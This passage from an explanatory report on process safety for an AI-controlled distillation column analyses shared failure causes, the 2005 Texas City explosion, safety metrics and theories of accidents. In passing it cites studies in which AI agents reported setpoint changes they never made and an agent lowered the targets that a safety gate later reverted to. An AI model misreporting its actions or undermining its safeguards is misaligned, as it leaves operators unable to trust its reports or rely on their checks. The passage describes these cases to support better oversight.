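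Shared historical data can be a less visible link between an AI and its safeguards. Suppose the company trains the AI on five summers in which the cooling water never exceeded 26°C, and fits the safety filter's model to the same records. In a heatwave the water reaches 32°C and the condenser can handle less vapour. The AI commands too much steam, and the filter allows it because its model also overestimates the condenser's capacity. Engineers can weaken this link by building the filter's model from the condenser's known capacity and using the records only to check it.

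If one vendor supplies both the controller and the software that monitors it, one faulty update can affect both. If their shared data feed freezes, the monitor may keep finding small prediction errors while the column's actual state drifts away from the frozen readings. Buying from two vendors does not help if both products depend on the same cloud service. The plant can find such links by disconnecting each outside service for an hour and listing what stops working.

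A safeguard can also inherit a fault from the controller it checks. In Rosenthal's simulated tests, the gate fell back on the last targets it had accepted, which the agent had already lowered. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a fallback setpoint in advance.

A budget cut can weaken several layers in the same month. One manager might postpone the trip test, another might cancel practice shifts, and a third might leave a change reviewer's post vacant. Each knows only about their own saving, and nobody assesses the combined effect.

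Trust can have the same result without any cut. Operators may watch the pressure less closely because the trip will act, while engineers test the trip less often because the AI keeps the column steady. They may also inspect the relief valve less often because the trip comes first. If each of these three safeguards becomes twice as likely to fail, the frequency of a major release is:

1 per year × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 8 in 100,000 per year

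That is eight times the target, and each person has made only a modest change.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180. The accident, which did not involve AI, began in a distillation column. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) traces the accident's causes to every level of the company.

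While restarting the 52-metre column after a month of maintenance, operators pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without removing any. The level transmitter covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres and was wrongly calibrated for the liquid. At 1:04 pm it showed 2.4 metres and falling, while the true level was 48 metres. Ten minutes later, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that led down to three relief valves.

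The relief valves opened, as they should have, and released about 196,500 litres of liquid into pipework leading to a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, the liquid evaporated as it fell, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour.

An earlier safety review had dismissed overfilling as not credible because the level transmitter and its alarm would prevent it. The column had no automatic shutdown for a high level. Yet the list of critical equipment omitted both instruments, and CSB found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years. The people who judged the relief system adequate were therefore relying on instruments that the maintenance staff had no special reason to look after.

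Supervisors knew before the restart that the transmitter needed repair, but decided there was too little time to fix it. The day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their alarm checks, then initialled the procedure as if the checks were complete. These choices followed years of cost-cutting. BP had set targets for budget cuts of 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005, and the central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. In 2004 the refinery's managers chose to rely more on people than on new hardware, while acknowledging a "shrinking margin for human error".

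A 2001 change-control review had already identified one of the resulting weaknesses and called for two control-room operators at any start-up, but managers did not apply this to the column. On the day, one operator was running three units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in steady operation. That operator had worked 29 days in a row.

The trailers where people died had also not been properly reviewed. The team reviewing the first trailer did not know how to do the required blast analysis and attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Nine more trailers were then added with no review. All 15 people who died were in or near trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the drum. A separate pre-start-up review would have required managers to clear unneeded people from the area, but the coordinator did not know it applied.

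The control-room operator thought the level was normal because a second high-level alarm had not sounded, but that alarm was broken. The first alarm had been active since 3:09 am, but it was little help to the operator because crews routinely filled the column past the alarm's set point. In 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including this one, the level had gone beyond the transmitter's range. Crews filled the column higher than the written procedure allowed because they feared that too little liquid would damage the furnace.

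The liquid that began to leave the column at 12:59 pm was hot, and it warmed the incoming feed as it passed through a heat exchanger. The warmer feed helped to boil the column's contents and push them over the top. Draining the column was the right response, but it began three hours late, and by then it hastened the release.

Managers could have learned of the earlier start-ups from the refinery's computers. BP had software to report breaches of operating limits, but nobody had switched on the reporting function, and the software had no limit for a high level in this column. Executives considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved, although injury rates are a misleading measure of this kind of risk. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

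In March 2025, CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* listed 25 of the investigation's 26 recommendations as closed. The one still open is for OSHA to require change reviews for mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. BP had not done such reviews, and CSB concluded that they would have made the disaster less likely.

### Which links would carry over to an AI controller

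An AI controller would have received the same false level reading as the operator. If it had learned from the earlier start-ups, in which crews habitually overfilled the column, it would probably have treated an overfilled column as normal.

Software could also have caught the mistake. The inflow was about 20,000 barrels a day, and a faulty meter showed about 4,100 leaving. Even these figures implied that more than 300,000 litres had accumulated in three hours, over half the column's volume. The operator's displays showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. A simple subtraction with an alarm would have caught the mistake, so the case supports better monitoring more than AI.

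Fatigue and the poor handover between shifts would not affect an AI controller in the same way, though they would still affect the people supervising it. The open stack and the trailers would have been just as dangerous whatever controlled the column.

Unlike the column at Texas City, the example column has an automatic trip and a relief valve that discharges to a flare. But its trip measures pressure. At Texas City, the pressure had risen above its alarm setting by 12:41 pm, but the liquid was already about 43 metres deep. The operators blamed overheating and vented the column. A pressure trip might have stopped the start-up at that point, but a working level trip would have acted hours earlier. The company should therefore check whether the example column can overfill and, if so, add a level trip with its own sensor.

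### Measures that should reach the executives

According to the OECD, missing or inadequate information for strategic decisions is a recurring feature of past accidents. After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute published RP 754, a standard that sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. The CSB describes the first two tiers as suitable for nationwide public reporting and the other two as meant for use within a plant.

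The table gives six internal measures for the example column, with illustrative thresholds. If a measure crosses its threshold, a manager must make a decision, not just note the figure.

| Measure | Threshold | Required decision | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands on the alarm, trip or relief valve | Two in 12 months | Run at 4.8 bar until engineers have recalculated the risk | Record a real demand as a test or an instrument fault |
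| Breaches of 5.1 bar | Eight in a month, if about three is normal | Restrict the AI to the range of its supervised trial | Average the readings so that short peaks disappear |
| Hours with the trip bypassed | Nine in 12 months | Shut the column down for further work on the trip, unless an executive approves a bypass | Feed the trip a false normal signal and log no bypass |
| Overrides, by reason | Three for the same reason in a month | Keep the AI off until an engineer has investigated | Record the reason as "other", or discourage overrides |
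| Overdue changes | Any that affects the AI, its limits or the trip | Keep the AI off until the review is complete | Extend the deadline, or close the request with work unfinished |
| Time with the AI off | 30 days in a year | An executive decides whether to repair or withdraw it | Leave the AI connected but fix its setpoint |

The nine-hour threshold comes from the risk calculation. The trip is allowed to fail 1 time in 100, and hidden faults already account for 0.009 of that 0.01. The remaining 0.001, as a fraction of a year, is just under nine hours.

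The threshold for demands is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting a rise in the true rate. If that rate is one a year, as the company assumes, two or more demands will still occur by chance in about 26 per cent of years. Raising the threshold from two to three would reduce these false alarms to 8 per cent of years, but it would also cut the chance of detecting a doubled rate in a given year from 59 to 32 per cent. A two-week review at 4.8 bar costs up to £56,000 in lost output, so the better chance of detection justifies the extra false alarms at the lower threshold.

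Texas City provides examples of gaming as well as neglect. Besides the supervisor who initialled unfinished checks, maintenance staff were allowed to close jobs when the work had not been done. The best defence is to take each figure from a record that anyone judged by that figure cannot edit, and to compare it with a second record. For example, the bypass hours in the trip's own log should match those on the work permits.

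Bonuses are harder to get right. At Texas City, managers completed 95 per cent of process-safety actions on time in 2002 but 79 per cent in 2004, after the measure was removed from the bonus formula. But paying for a good figure encourages people to falsify it. It would be safer to reward managers for making the required decision on time, even if the figure that triggered it was bad.

Warnings can be lost when reports are summarized for senior managers. BP's staff condensed each level's reports for the level above, and a 2004 report to the chief executive praised safety progress without mentioning three major accidents at Texas City that had killed three people. Plants should therefore report every crossed threshold to the responsible executive separately, not only in a summary. This matters even more if a language model writes the summaries, since Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes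 they had never made.

### Whether more layers make a plant safer

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. These technologies are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another before anyone can intervene. In Perrow's view, extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding parts that interact, hiding faults and leading managers to run the plant harder.

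Sharma and Pursiainen apply this idea to AI in critical infrastructure and expect small disturbances to spread through connected systems and grow into large failures. They offer no measurements, but the example column shows why the concern is reasonable. Its pressure loop, alarm, trip and relief valve form six pairs that can interact. Adding an AI controller, a filter and a drift monitor raises the number of pairs to 21. Somebody has to check these interactions, even though most will be harmless.

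Defence in depth means using several different safeguards in succession, because every safeguard sometimes fails. Shared causes of failure reduce the benefit of a second layer but seldom remove it. Even with the faulty gauge, the alarm response and trip fail together about 6 times in 1,000, compared with about 15 in 1,000 for the trip alone.

Texas City partly supports both positions. The heat exchanger turned a sensible correction into a faster release, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But most of the failures were familiar. Another column in the same unit had overfilled in 1994 after its level transmitter gave operators a misleading reading. Perrow distinguished accidents caused by unexpected interactions from those in which known parts fail in a foreseeable sequence, and Texas City fits the second description better. A working level trip or a properly sized flare system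 would probably have prevented the deaths.

MIT engineer Nancy Leveson sets out a third view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats accidents as failures of control, in which people or equipment do not enforce a safety rule, often because their model of the process is wrong. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works. At Texas City, the operator believed the column held 2.4 metres of liquid, and executives believed a falling injury rate meant a safer refinery. Both needed better feedback, which another relief valve would not have provided.

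An engineer using Leveson's method would ask when each possible action becomes dangerous. For instance, raising the column's setpoint is dangerous if the cooling-water flow is falling, so the AI's limits need a flow reading as well as a pressure reading. The method is good at finding missing rules like this. It does not calculate how often a release will occur, so the company still needs the layer of protection analysis to decide between one valve and two.

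The three views lead to different advice about the automatic steam cut at 5.2 bar. Perrow's argument favours leaving the column at 4.8 bar, where it needs no new equipment. Defence in depth favours installing the cut and running at 5.0 bar. Leveson's approach would first require the engineers to establish what the cut must prevent and how anyone would know if it stopped working.

On these figures, Perrow's option is better unless the new equipment is fully separate. Without counting on the operator to step in, the column at 5.0 bar would have a major release once in 10,000 years. An independent steam cut that fails 1 time in 10 would reduce this to the target of once in 100,000 years. But if the cut closes the same valve as the trip, and that valve accounts for 0.006 of the trip's 0.01 probability of failure, there would be about 6 major releases in 100,000 years, six times the target. If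 the company will not pay for a second valve, it should keep the column at 4.8 bar.
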